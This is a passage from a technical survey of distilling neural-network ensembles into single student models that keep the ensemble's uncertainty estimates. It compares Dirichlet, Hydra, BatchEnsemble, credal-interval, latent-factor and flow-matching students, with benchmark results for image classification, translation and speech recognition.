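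The Dirichlet student's uncertainty closely followed the ensemble's when the student was given the reference correction, but not when it continued from its own output. Fathullah and colleagues therefore used the plain student to generate the correction and the Dirichlet student to estimate the uncertainty from that correction, which takes two networks instead of five. Sending the most uncertain 10% of sentences to a person then raised the score to 80.5, compared with 81.0 for the ensemble. Sending the longest sentences instead would have given 80.1, so the uncertainty estimate added little.

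Ryabinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of ten English–German translation models, trained on the standard WMT17 collection of translated sentences, into single networks. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation. A single model scored 28.8 and the ensemble scored 30.1. The plain student scored 29.4 and the Dirichlet student, trained with the repaired loss, scored 29.5, so each kept about half of the ensemble's gain over a single model.

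On the reference translations, however, both students had a negative log-likelihood of 1.52, worse than 1.46 for a single model and 1.33 for the ensemble. They assigned lower probability to the human wording because they had learned from the ensemble's own translations, which are more uniform than human ones.

The detection test used four kinds of unusual input: English sentences with their tokens shuffled, transcripts of English speech, and German and French sentences given to a model that takes English input. A sentence's uncertainty is the average over its tokens and over several candidate translations. Each pair in this table again lists total uncertainty first and knowledge uncertainty second, with knowledge uncertainty measured as reverse mutual information.

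| Input | Single model | Ensemble | Plain student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 80.7% | 83.7% / 97.4% | 79.5% | 78.3% / 97.1% |
| Speech | 73.7% | 67.8% / 73.7% | 75.9% | 77.0% / 78.5% |
| German | 32.8% | 39.5% / 82.4% | 35.4% | 38.3% / 70.9% |
| French | 27.1% | 25.0% / 73.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% / 60.1% |

Learning the spread clearly helped here. Every model had lower total uncertainty on German and French input than on ordinary English, which is why the scores are far below 50%. A system that relied on a plain student would therefore trust the German and French sentences more than the English ones. The Dirichlet student's disagreement signal was higher on the German and French input, as it should be, though its scores were 11.5 and 13.5 points below the ensemble's. It nearly matched the ensemble on shuffled sentences and scored 4.8 points higher on speech transcripts.

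The ensemble was the worst at a different task, finding poor translations of ordinary sentences. Using total uncertainty to rank the translations, Ryabinin and colleagues report scores of 36.0% for a single model, 30.2% for the ensemble and 35.9% for the Dirichlet student, where 0% is a random ordering and 100% a perfect one. Ranking by the student's measure of disagreement instead gave 35.8%.

Distillation worked less well for speech recognition. The team distilled six recognisers with 5,000 possible tokens, and the Dirichlet student got 7.1% of words wrong, compared with 6.1% for a single model, 6.2% for the plain student and 4.2% for the ensemble. The Dirichlet student's negative log-likelihood of 0.25 was still closer to the ensemble's 0.20 than to the single model's 0.35. Its knowledge uncertainty in the usual sense scored exactly 50% on all three unfamiliar sets, so it was no use for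 detecting them. Ryabinin and colleagues suspect that the student needed longer training, and note that speech models' extremely confident predictions cause numerical problems even with the new target.

### Modelling the raw scores

Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, abandoned the Dirichlet. They had seen the original loss diverge on a toy problem with just three classes, because the teacher was very confident in places, so the number of classes is not the only cause of trouble. Their student predicts the members' raw scores instead. For each class it outputs a centre μ_y and a scale σ_y of a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak and long tails. The loss for one member and one class is

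|z_y − μ_y| / σ_y + ln σ_y

where z_y is now the member's score, after a shift that makes the members comparable. Unlike a Dirichlet, this gives each class its own spread. The extra outputs enlarged the smaller of their translation models from 61 to 78 million parameters.

They also used a teacher that takes less compute to train, a snapshot ensemble, which consists of copies of a model saved during one training run as the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. Training five such copies took 1.5 times as much compute as training one model, compared with 5 times for five separate models. On English–German translation, a single model scored 25.85 BLEU, the snapshot ensemble scored 26.54, and the students distilled from it all reached about 27.

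The next table gives detection scores by knowledge uncertainty for three kinds of text. The ensemble in it consists of five separately trained models.

| Unfamiliar text | Ensemble | Dirichlet student | Laplace student | Ensemble with fitted Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical articles | 61.9% | 57.1% | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| Reddit comments | 63.7% | 65.6% | 66.8% | 56.1% |
| Specialised Wikipedia articles | 44.0% | 36.2% | 48.8% | 55.4% |

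The Dirichlet student, trained with the repaired loss, fell short of the ensemble on two of the three sets. The Laplace student beat the ensemble on all three, which a faithful copy could not have done. For the results in the last column, Fathullah and colleagues fitted a Laplace distribution to the ensemble's own scores at test time and drew new predictions from it, without using a student. This raised detection of medical text by 10 points and of Wikipedia articles by 11, but made Reddit comments harder to detect. Much of the student's advantage therefore seems to come from the shape of the Laplace distribution rather than from anything it learned about the ensemble's members.

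Sentence length also affected detection. The ensemble was more certain about longer sentences, and the medical and Wikipedia texts have longer sentences than the news test set. The Laplace student's total uncertainty hardly varied with length. This insensitivity is useful in practice, but it again means a student can beat its teacher at detection without preserving the teacher's disagreement.

### Language models and flexible distributions, 2025–2026

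Nemani and colleagues returned to the original Dirichlet loss for a language model that sorts texts into two or ten classes, which is few enough for training to converge. Their student's parameters are also always above 1. After training on Amazon reviews, the student used total uncertainty to distinguish film reviews from Amazon reviews with an AUROC of 82%, compared with 40% for the teacher and 45% for a plain student. Its score of 100% on questions from Yahoo Answers is misleading because the Yahoo task has ten classes and the Amazon task has two. The student's total uncertainty on Yahoo averaged 2.16 nats, while the maximum for two classes is 0.69, so the difference in the number of classes could separate the texts by itself.

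As with the Laplace student, the Dirichlet student cannot have learned this ability from its teacher, which lacks it. Nemani and colleagues attribute the improvement to early stopping and to a regularising effect of the Dirichlet. On YouTube comments, however, the Dirichlet student was worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 9.7%, compared with 3.1% for the teacher and 1.5% for the plain student.

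In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2025) still find a significant gap between ensembles and their students. They attribute it to the students' limited capacity and the ensemble members' lack of disagreement on the training data. They measured the teacher's diversity as 0.0018 on ordinary training images and 0.1436, about 80 times as much, when they used a strategy meant to bring out disagreement.

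Park and colleagues' student assumes no particular shape for the spread of the members' predictions. A fixed network extracts features from the image once. A small network then turns random noise, step by step, into a set of scores that one of the members might have produced for that image. Each set takes as few as five runs of the small network. Park and colleagues report that this student captured more of the teacher's diversity than Ryabinin and colleagues' method did, and that its advantage grew as the teacher became more diverse.

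Other recent work on language models distils the variety in one model's answers instead of the disagreement among several networks. In *Dist2ill*, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025) train a model to write several candidate answers in one pass and give each a probability. For classification, their student matches only the teacher's averaged prediction, as in plain distillation. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the prompt alone, the distribution of meanings among a language model's sampled answers. Neither target distinguishes a question with several good answers from one on which separately trained models would disagree.

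## Students with one output per ensemble member

A Dirichlet distribution fits some patterns of disagreement badly. A student can avoid this problem by having a separate output for each ensemble member and calculating its average prediction and three uncertainties from these outputs, as the ensemble does. But the student needs fewer computing resources than the ensemble only if its outputs share most of the network, and sharing tends to make them agree.

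### Hydra's shared body and separate heads

Tran and colleagues call their student Hydra. Its body, the early layers of the network, runs once per input and passes its result to M heads, each with its own softmax. Head m copies member m:

loss = average over x of (1/M) Σ_m KL( p_m(·|x) ‖ q_m(·|x) )

Here q_m is the output of head m. When the student has a single output, its loss includes the members' knowledge uncertainty as a constant term, which separate heads can remove. For the earlier pair of members that output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), this term is 0.637, and it falls to zero once each head matches its member.

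The team first trained the body with one head on the ensemble's average prediction. They then copied that head once per member and trained each copy on its own member's predictions. Without this starting point, training sometimes failed to converge.

The main test used an ensemble of 50 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. Each Hydra head was a copy of the network's last residual block.

| Model | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Knowledge uncertainty | Computation (one network = 1) |
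|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 92.3% | 0.239 | 0.106 | 50 |
| Plain student | 89.3% | 0.360 | – | 1 |
| Dirichlet student | 87.3% | 0.439 | 0.028 | 1 |
| Hydra | 89.9% | 0.318 | 0.007 | 6.7 |

Hydra closed 20% of the accuracy gap between the plain student and the ensemble, and 35% of the log-likelihood gap. But it had 14 times as many parameters as the plain student, and the comparison did not include a plain student of that size, so the extra capacity could explain some of the improvement.

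Hydra's heads hardly disagreed. Their knowledge uncertainty was 7% of the ensemble's, compared with 27% for the Dirichlet student. Tran and colleagues also measured how far each student's knowledge uncertainty was from the ensemble's on individual images. On the CIFAR-10 test set, Hydra's average error was 0.098, only slightly lower than the 0.106 for a student that always output zero.

The results on handwritten digits were more encouraging. When the team rotated the digits, Hydra's knowledge uncertainty differed from the ensemble's by 0.053 on average, compared with 0.294 for the Dirichlet student. On pictures of clothing, which are unfamiliar to a digit classifier, the Dirichlet student was closer to the ensemble (0.164 against 0.272). Tran and colleagues did not report how well either student's disagreement separated familiar from unfamiliar images.

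Separate heads also work for predicting numbers, where a Dirichlet does not apply. Each head outputs a bell curve, so the student can represent several peaks, while a plain student can represent only one. Hydra had a better log-likelihood than the plain student on eight of nine standard data sets, and the two were nearly tied on the ninth.

### The cost of more members and classes

The published totals imply that each CIFAR-10 head added about 12% of a full network's computation and 27% of its parameters. A student with five heads would need about as much computation as 1.5 networks. With 50 members, the heads account for most of Hydra's computation, and the ensemble needs about 7.5 times as much computation as Hydra. With heads of this size, that ratio could never exceed about 8.7, however many members the ensemble had.

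More classes also make the heads larger, since each head has its own final layer with weights for every class. In a translation model, that layer might take 1,000 features and output probabilities for 40,000 tokens, which requires 40 million weights. Ten heads would need 400 million weights, and the student would compute 400,000 probabilities for each token it generated. A Dirichlet student would need only 40,000 outputs.

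Using fewer heads than members can save computation. Ferianc and Rodrigues (2022) tried this in *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation* with a variant of Hydra called Hydra+. Its loss adds three terms to Hydra's. One trains every head on the correct labels, another matches the average of the heads to the average of the members, and the third pushes each head's weights away from the heads' average weights.

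In one experiment on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 20 ResNet-18 networks was distilled into Hydra and Hydra+. With 20 heads, Hydra+ needed 37% of the ensemble's computation and had a calibration error of 3.7%, compared with 4.6% for the ensemble and 4.8% for Hydra. It misclassified 11.5% of the images, compared with 10.9% for the ensemble and 11.4% for Hydra. With five heads, each head copied four members and could learn only their average. The error rate of Hydra+ was then slightly lower, at 11.3%, but its calibration error rose to 6.5%.

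On toy problems, most of Hydra+'s knowledge uncertainty came from the term that pushes the weights apart. That term contains no information about the ensemble, so the heads do not necessarily disagree on the same inputs as the members. Copying individual members also mattered. When Ferianc and Rodrigues shuffled the members among the heads, the students captured none of the ensemble's uncertainty. They also found that students of small ensembles, such as those with five members, captured almost none of it under any settings. This is a serious limitation because five is a common size.

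### Agreement on the training images

*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* gives a reason why separate outputs may not be enough. Large networks classify nearly all their training images correctly and confidently, so the members of an ensemble give almost the same answers on them. In the paper's ensemble of four ResNet-32 networks, the average KL divergence between pairs of members was very small on the CIFAR-10 training images and much larger on the test images. A student trained on the same images as the ensemble therefore sees very little of the disagreement it is supposed to learn.

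The loss has the same problem. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.999 and 0.995 to the correct one of two classes. Two identical heads that output the average would have a loss of 0.0007, compared with 0.637 in the earlier example, so training would do almost nothing to separate them. A higher temperature would enlarge the difference, but the researchers found that a temperature of 1 gave the best log-likelihood for their CIFAR-100 networks.

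Their remedy is to change each training image slightly so that the members disagree about it. They adapted a technique called output diversified sampling, which other researchers had developed for attacking image classifiers. At each training step, it works as follows:

1. Pick one member r at random, and draw a random weight w_y between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. Find the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the weighted sum of that member's probabilities.
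3. Move the image a small, fixed distance η in that direction.
4. Run every member on the changed image, and train each of the student's outputs on its own member's prediction.

The changed image is

x̃ = x + η · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇_x Σ_y w_y p_r(y|x)

If the weights are 0.9 for "cat" and −0.7 for "dog", for example, the change will tend to raise the chosen member's output for "cat" and lower its output for "dog". The other members have learned somewhat different functions, so the same change moves their predictions by different amounts. Calculating a separate direction for every member would take much longer, and one was enough. Even directions calculated from a network outside the ensemble increased the members' disagreement.

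Two members can agree on an image and still respond differently when it changes. Training on changed images teaches the student how each member's prediction varies around the original. Random noise is much less effective because most random changes to an image have little to do with what distinguishes the classes. In the experiments, adding random noise barely changed how much the members disagreed.

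The changes to the training images must not be too misleading, either. The researchers also tried adversarial changes, which push an image towards a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, students trained on these images reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for students trained on unchanged images.

### BatchEnsemble students

The students in these experiments were BatchEnsembles, a design that Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, introduced to reduce the memory an ensemble needs. All members share one weight matrix W in each layer, and member m multiplies it entry by entry with a small matrix of its own:

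W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

The symbol ∘ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The list r_m has one number for each input of the layer, and s_m has one for each output. Member m's weight from input i to output j is the shared weight times the i-th number in r_m and the j-th number in s_m, so each member rescales the layer's inputs and outputs but uses the same shared weights in between. The matrix that multiplies the shared weights has rank one. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each member adds 2,000 numbers to the million shared weights, so four members need 1.008 million numbers, compared with 4 million for four separate layers.

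This saves memory, but not much arithmetic. The members already differ in the first layer, so each needs its own pass through the network. Wen and colleagues process all the passes as one large batch, which uses hardware that would otherwise be idle, and report a threefold speed-up over four separate networks. *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* later reported a smaller benefit, with a BatchEnsemble of four taking 0.288 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.390 for the full ensemble and 0.107 for a single network.

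The next table shows the 2021 results on CIFAR-100 with four Wide ResNet-28-10 networks as the teacher. For the last column, the researchers adjusted each model's temperature after training.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 82.5% | 3.5% | 0.676 | 0.661 |
| BatchEnsemble trained on labels | 80.3% | 9.4% | 0.900 | 0.755 |
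| Distilled on ordinary images | 80.5% | 7.3% | 0.803 | 0.744 |
| Distilled on images with random noise | 80.4% | 7.0% | 0.816 | 0.761 |
| Distilled on diversified images | 81.9% | 2.3% | 0.680 | 0.674 |

Distillation on ordinary images closed only 8% of the accuracy gap between the label-trained BatchEnsemble and the full ensemble, while distillation on diversified images closed 71%. The improvement in calibration is less impressive, because adjusting the temperature alone reduced the ordinary-image student's calibration error to 2.1%, compared with 2.6% for the diversified-image student. But the diversified-image student's advantage in log-likelihood remained after the adjustment. By that measure, it matched an ensemble of about 3.3 separate networks, and the ordinary-image student matched one of about 1.6.

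The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy did not improve and the adjusted log-likelihood went from 0.188 to 0.181. It also depended on the student's capacity. A much narrower student on CIFAR-100 gained only 0.8 points of accuracy.

On the CIFAR-10 test images, members of the label-trained BatchEnsemble hardly disagreed with each other, and neither did members of the students distilled on ordinary or noisy images. Members of the student distilled on diversified images disagreed substantially more.

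On damaged CIFAR-100 photographs, diversified images reduced the student's calibration error from 21.6% to 10.4%, close to the ensemble's 9.6%. On damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, they reduced it only from 19.6% to 17.8% and lowered accuracy by about two points. When the researchers showed the CIFAR-100 models unfamiliar images of house numbers, the student's total uncertainty averaged 2.07 nats, almost the same as the ensemble's 2.09. The researchers did not report knowledge uncertainty on these images, so the result doesn't show whether the student's members disagreed about them.

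### Averaging the members into one network

*Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*, by some of the same researchers, removes the extra passes. It trains a BatchEnsemble student in the usual way, one member of the student for each member of the teacher, and then averages the rank-one matrices:

W_final = W ∘ (1/M) Σ_m r_m s_mᵀ

The result, called latent BatchEnsemble, is a single ordinary network. Averaging the weights of two networks usually gives a poor network, because the loss is often high between them. The researchers found this high-loss region between the members of a distilled BatchEnsemble. To avoid it, they initialized every entry of r_m and s_m to 1 and added a penalty that pulled the entries back towards 1, which kept the members close enough for their average to work.

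They also diversified the images in a new way, by searching for changes that make two members of the teacher disagree while two members of the student still agree. The student has most to learn about disagreement from the resulting images. The table shows accuracy with both improvements and the share of the ensemble's gain that each student retained.

| Data set and number of members | Single network | Ensemble | Plain student | Latent BatchEnsemble |
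|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four | 93.1% | 94.7% | 93.7% (39%) | 94.0% (54%) |
| CIFAR-100, four | 77.9% | 81.4% | 79.1% (34%) | 80.0% (61%) |
| TinyImageNet, four | 64.8% | 69.3% | 68.9% (91%) | 69.1% (97%) |
| ImageNet, two | 76.8% | 78.0% | 77.0% (18%) | 77.4% (50%) |

The diversified images improved the student more than the averaging did. On CIFAR-100, the plain student's negative log-likelihood was 1.038. Latent BatchEnsemble reduced it to 0.993 with ordinary images and to 0.792 with diversified ones. The calibration error fell from 13.0% to 12.4% and then to 6.7%, still slightly worse than the 6.0% of a single network trained on labels. These comparisons did not include a plain student trained on diversified images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires separate members during training.

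Training took 5.3 hours, compared with 1.6 for the plain student, but the two ran equally fast afterwards. However, like a plain student, the averaged network can't be used to measure disagreement between ensemble members.

### Do the members of a BatchEnsemble disagree?

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* measured the knowledge uncertainty of a four-member BatchEnsemble. It used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with randomly chosen units switched off.

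| Test images | Ensemble of four | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| House numbers | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 |

The BatchEnsemble's knowledge uncertainty was about 4% to 5% of the ensemble's. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble's members had nearly identical weights and almost always chose the same class.

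The paper also offers a geometric explanation, which is that the weights a BatchEnsemble can reach form a vanishingly small part of those that separate networks can reach. This is weak evidence by itself, since the same is true of almost any design with fewer parameters. A more flexible version for convolutional layers raised knowledge uncertainty on images of house numbers from 0.010 to 0.043, but this was still far below the ensemble's, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower.

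These models learned from the correct labels and were not distilled from an ensemble. All four members therefore had the same target on every image, and little besides their random starting values could make them differ. In distillation, each member of the student has its own target, so the result may not hold there.

It probably does apply to students distilled on ordinary training images, because the targets are almost the same on those images. This fits the low disagreement measured in such students in the 2021 experiments. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-100, a BatchEnsemble distilled on ordinary images performed almost the same as a plain student despite using four passes, with an accuracy of 78.9% against 79.1% and a negative log-likelihood of 1.035 against 1.038.

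When students were distilled on diversified images, their members disagreed more and their predictions improved, so the rank-one design allows more disagreement than training on labels produces. The 2026 study also used smaller networks and shorter training than Wen and colleagues did, and it acknowledges that larger models might behave differently.

### Separate small students

Giving each student its own network makes almost no difference to calibration, which suggests that shared weights are not the main problem. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* distilled each ensemble member into a separate small network. On CIFAR-100, these students had a calibration error of 12.9%, compared with 12.7% for Hydra, 13.4% for latent BatchEnsemble and 1.4% for the original ensemble.

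Sharing did more harm when the researchers distilled four fine-tuned language models into a smaller type of model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, separate students had a calibration error of 13.1%, compared with 23.3% for Hydra and 25.6% for latent BatchEnsemble. The separate students were also better calibrated on the two other language tasks.

On tasks that involved predicting numbers, the researchers checked how often the true value fell within each model's 95% interval. On Boston house prices, it did so 96.1% of the time for the ensemble, 94.1% for separate small networks, 90.9% for BatchEnsemble and 90.0% for Hydra. BatchEnsemble and Hydra, the students with shared weights, were therefore too confident. On power-plant data, however, their intervals contained the true value slightly more often than the ensemble's did. The researchers' explanation for the overconfidence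 is that small networks vary less than large ones and that sharing weights reduces the variation further.

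## Students that predict probability intervals or latent factors

Separate outputs for each ensemble member tend to agree too much, and a Dirichlet fits many patterns of disagreement badly. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, showed that distribution distillation doesn't depend on the Dirichlet. A developer can choose another distribution and train the student to make the members' outputs likely under it:

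loss = − average over x of (1/M) Σ_m log v( z_m ; g(x) )

Here z_m is the output of member m, and v is the density of the chosen distribution, whose parameters are the student's output g(x). The Dirichlet loss of Malinin and colleagues is the case where z_m is a probability vector and v is a Dirichlet density.

For classification, Lindqvist and colleagues used the members' raw scores relative to the score of the last class. The student outputs a separate normal distribution for each score. It runs once per input, and sampling from these distributions then simulates as many members as needed.

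A separate spread for each class helps in the earlier example where two members disagree about two classes but both give the third a probability of 1%. The best-fitting Dirichlet gives the third class 23% on average, while bell curves fitted to the scores give it about 7%. Separate spreads don't help when two members output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). Most draws from a bell curve fall between these extremes, so knowledge uncertainty is 0.43, which is no better than the Dirichlet's value and below the ensemble's 0.64.

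The framework also covers networks that predict numbers. In one test, ten small networks learned a noisy sine curve from points between −3 and 3. The student learned from the ensemble's predictions between −5 and 5, and reproduced the members' growing disagreement outside the original range. On five standard data sets, the student's typical error was close to the ensemble's (4.33 against 4.31 for power-plant output), but its negative log-likelihood was worse on all five (3.67 against 3.10 for the same data).

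On damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, the student's calibration error was comparable to its ten-member ensemble's. On ordinary photographs, the student was slightly less accurate than both the ensemble and a plain student. Lindqvist and colleagues see this as a trade-off between predicting the average and predicting the spread, and note that their loss has no way to adjust it.

### Lower and upper probabilities

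Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the members' predictions for each class by their range. Suppose three members give a photograph "cat" probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with the rest going to "dog". The interval for "cat" is then 0.5 to 0.9, and the interval for "dog" is 0.1 to 0.5. These intervals define a credal set, which contains every probability distribution whose class probabilities all fall within their intervals. In this example, the set includes (0.6, 0.4) but not (0.4, 0.6).

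The highest entropy of any distribution in the set, 0.693 nats at (0.5, 0.5), measures total uncertainty, and the lowest, 0.325 nats at (0.9, 0.1), measures data uncertainty. Their difference, 0.368, measures knowledge uncertainty. The usual formula gives only 0.068 for the same three members, so the two measures are on different scales.

To classify the photograph, the method also needs a single distribution. It moves the same fraction β of the way up every interval, choosing β so that the results add up to 1:

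p*_k = lower_k + β · (upper_k − lower_k), where β = (1 − Σ_j lower_j) / Σ_j (upper_j − lower_j)

In the example, β is 0.5 and p* is (0.7, 0.3), which happens to equal the members' average. In general, p* need not equal the average, because it depends only on the extreme members. If four members give "cat" 0.65 and a fifth gives it 0.1, the average is 0.54, but p* gives "cat" only 0.375 and the predicted class changes to "dog". A single unusual member can have a large effect on what the student learns.

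For C classes, the student has 2C + 1 outputs: the distribution p*, the width of each interval, and β. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the ensemble's p* and the student's, plus the squared errors in the widths and in β. Wang and colleagues distilled ensembles of five VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. In the table, "disagreement" means knowledge uncertainty, calculated from the intervals for the interval student and in the usual way for the others.

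| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection, total uncertainty | Detection, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 91.8% | 6.4% | 89.4% | – |
| Ensemble of five | 93.5% | 1.5% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| Plain student | 92.2% | 6.9% | 91.1% | – |
| Dirichlet student | 91.1% | 3.8% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Interval student | 92.2% | 6.7% | 92.5% | 93.6% |

The interval student detected house numbers better than its own teacher. But Wang and colleagues scored the ensemble with the ordinary entropies, so the comparison mixes the effect of distillation with that of a different uncertainty score. Calculating interval scores for the ensemble too would have separated the two effects. The interval student's advantage over plain distillation depended on the network. With pre-trained ResNet-50 networks, the interval student reached 96.7% and the plain student 94.0%, but with ResNet-18 the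 plain student was slightly ahead (89.2% against 88.8%).

The interval student kept only about a quarter of the ensemble's gain in accuracy and none of its gain in calibration. With ResNet-18, its calibration error was 4.8%, against 4.9% for the plain student, 2.8% for the Dirichlet student and 1.8% for the ensemble. Its similarity to the plain student is unsurprising, since it learns p* much as a plain student learns the average. Wang and colleagues point out that a fair test would need a version of calibration error designed for sets of distributions.

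Using a larger ensemble didn't consistently improve the student either, although the ensemble itself got better at detection as it grew from 5 to 30 members.

In one test, five networks learned to recognise tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes from three hospitals. Images from two other hospitals, which used different scanners, served as unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues removed the most uncertain images step by step and averaged the accuracy on those that remained. On the unfamiliar data, the interval student averaged 97.1% and the ensemble at most 96.6%.

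All of these tasks have ten classes or fewer. With 100 or 1,000 classes, the members give almost every class a probability near zero, and Wang and colleagues warn that this could destabilise the part of the loss that trains the widths. They leave such tasks to future work.

### Latent factors shared across inputs

The distributions described so far treat each input separately. But an ensemble member that predicts a high price for one house may also tend to predict high prices for similar houses. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* includes such patterns by treating each member as one random draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. For a network that predicts one number, the model is

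f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x) · Z

The student outputs the average prediction μ(x) and a list of q numbers Φ(x), called factor loadings. The latent factors Z are q random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They differ between ensemble members but are the same for every input.

Suppose there is one factor and the student predicts prices for two houses. It outputs an average of 300 and a loading of 10 for the first house, and an average of 500 and a loading of 40 for the second. A member with Z = 1 predicts 310 and 540, while a member with Z = −1 predicts 290 and 460. The loadings show that the members disagree more about the second house and that their errors are positively correlated across the two houses.

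Nobody observes the members' factors, so the researchers fit the model with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current student, work out the likely values of each member's factors from its predictions.
2. Given those values, update the student so that the members' predictions become more likely.

The algorithm can settle on a poor solution if it starts badly, so the researchers begin by fitting the factors and the student together, with a penalty that keeps the factors close to a standard normal distribution. They recommend fitting the model on held-out data that resemble the inputs the student will receive.

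Drawing a new member takes one run of the student and a fresh Z. For classification, the model works on raw scores and uses a table of random factors instead of the list. Hydra also combines shared features with numbers specific to each member, but it learns those numbers as fixed weights, so it can only copy the members it was given.

The table shows results on CIFAR-100. The flow-matching student is the method of Park and colleagues.

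| Model | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 81.4% | 0.717 | 1.4% |
| Separate small networks | 79.3% | 1.041 | 12.9% |
| Dirichlet student | 67.6% | 1.236 | 7.4% |
| Flow-matching student | 64.2% | 1.674 | 11.4% |
| Latent-factor student | 79.7% | 0.897 | 9.5% |

The latent-factor student had the best accuracy and log-likelihood of any student, and closed 44% of the log-likelihood gap between separate small networks and the ensemble. Its calibration was still much worse than the ensemble's. The Dirichlet student had a lower calibration error on both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, although it was much less accurate on CIFAR-100.

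In experiments with fine-tuned language models, the latent-factor student had a calibration error of 9.7% when judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 13.1% for separate small models. On two other language tasks, their calibration errors were within about a percentage point of each other. On Boston house prices, the student's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.4% of the time, better than Hydra but worse than separate networks. The latent-factor student therefore restores some of the variation that small students lose, but it does not consistently preserve more than separate networks do. These experiments did not test how well the student detects unfamiliar inputs.

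### Generating members from noise

A Gaussian process still gives the members' scores on each input the shape of a bell curve, so it cannot represent two opposing camps. The flow-matching student of Park and colleagues avoids this by learning to turn random noise into members' scores. During training, it picks a random noise vector z₀, one member's scores z₁ and a time t between 0 and 1, then mixes the two:

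z_t = t · z₁ + (1 − t) · z₀

A small network takes as input a mixture of noise z₀ and a member's scores z₁, the time, and the image's features, and learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀. If the noise for one class is 3 and the member's score is 5, the halfway mixture is 4 and the direction is 2. To generate a new member, the network starts from fresh noise and moves in the directions it predicts.

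Several members can lie in different directions from the same starting point, so early on the network predicts roughly the average of those directions. Later, the predicted directions separate because each position is closer to some members than to others. With two members that score −4.6 and 4.6, noise that starts below zero ends up near −4.6, and noise that starts above zero ends up near 4.6.

Park and colleagues note that an earlier generative student used a related process, a diffusion Schrödinger bridge, but only to reach the ensemble's average, while their own student is meant to reproduce the full spread of the ensemble's predictions. The developers of a competing method reported its poor results in the CIFAR-100 table. Park and colleagues had found that its advantage grows with the teacher's diversity, so an ensemble whose members mostly agree may not be a good test of it.

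### Learning the spread from labels alone

All of these students need an ensemble to copy. Training one network to output a distribution over predictions using only the correct labels would take much less computation, and several methods do this. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the losses these methods use do not reward the network for representing its uncertainty faithfully.

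The basic loss is the average ordinary loss of predictions drawn from the network's distribution. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 6 of 10 tosses. A network that puts all its weight on a 0.6 probability of heads has an average log loss of 0.673. One that puts equal weight on 0.4 and 0.8 has a loss of 0.766, although its average prediction is also 0.6. Spreading the distribution out around the same average cannot lower the loss, by the same inequality that explains why averaging an ensemble's predictions does not raise it. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's distribution expresses complete certainty, however many times the coin has been tossed.

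A common remedy is to add a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from a flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that the result is still inappropriate if λ is too small, because the network is still certain from the start, or too large, because it never becomes certain. They do not establish whether some values in between might work. The table shows their simulation with a fair coin, where 0 means complete certainty about the probability of heads and 9.97 means complete ignorance.

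| Weight λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

After 10 tosses, the reported uncertainty can be almost anything, depending on a number the developer chose.

Bengs and colleagues explain that the usual way to learn a distribution over probability vectors requires a sample of such vectors, whereas labels supply only outcomes. An ensemble provides that sample, with one vector from each member. If the members disagree, a student that predicts too narrow a distribution has a high loss, so distillation trains the student to match their spread. But that spread reflects how much these particular networks disagree, which depends on how their developers trained them, and the members may agree on a wrong answer.

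### Noisy copies of one network

*Self-Distribution Distillation* generates a sample of probability vectors inside a single network. It multiplies the features entering the final layer by several different samples of random noise, and each sample gives a slightly different prediction. These predictions act as the teacher and learn from the correct labels. The same network without noise acts as the student. Its scores set the parameters of a Dirichlet, and training moves this Dirichlet closer to one fitted to the noisy predictions. Only the final layer has to run more than once during training, and the finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

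The next table compares this approach with an ensemble of five DenseNets on CIFAR-100. Detection is of house numbers, using total uncertainty.

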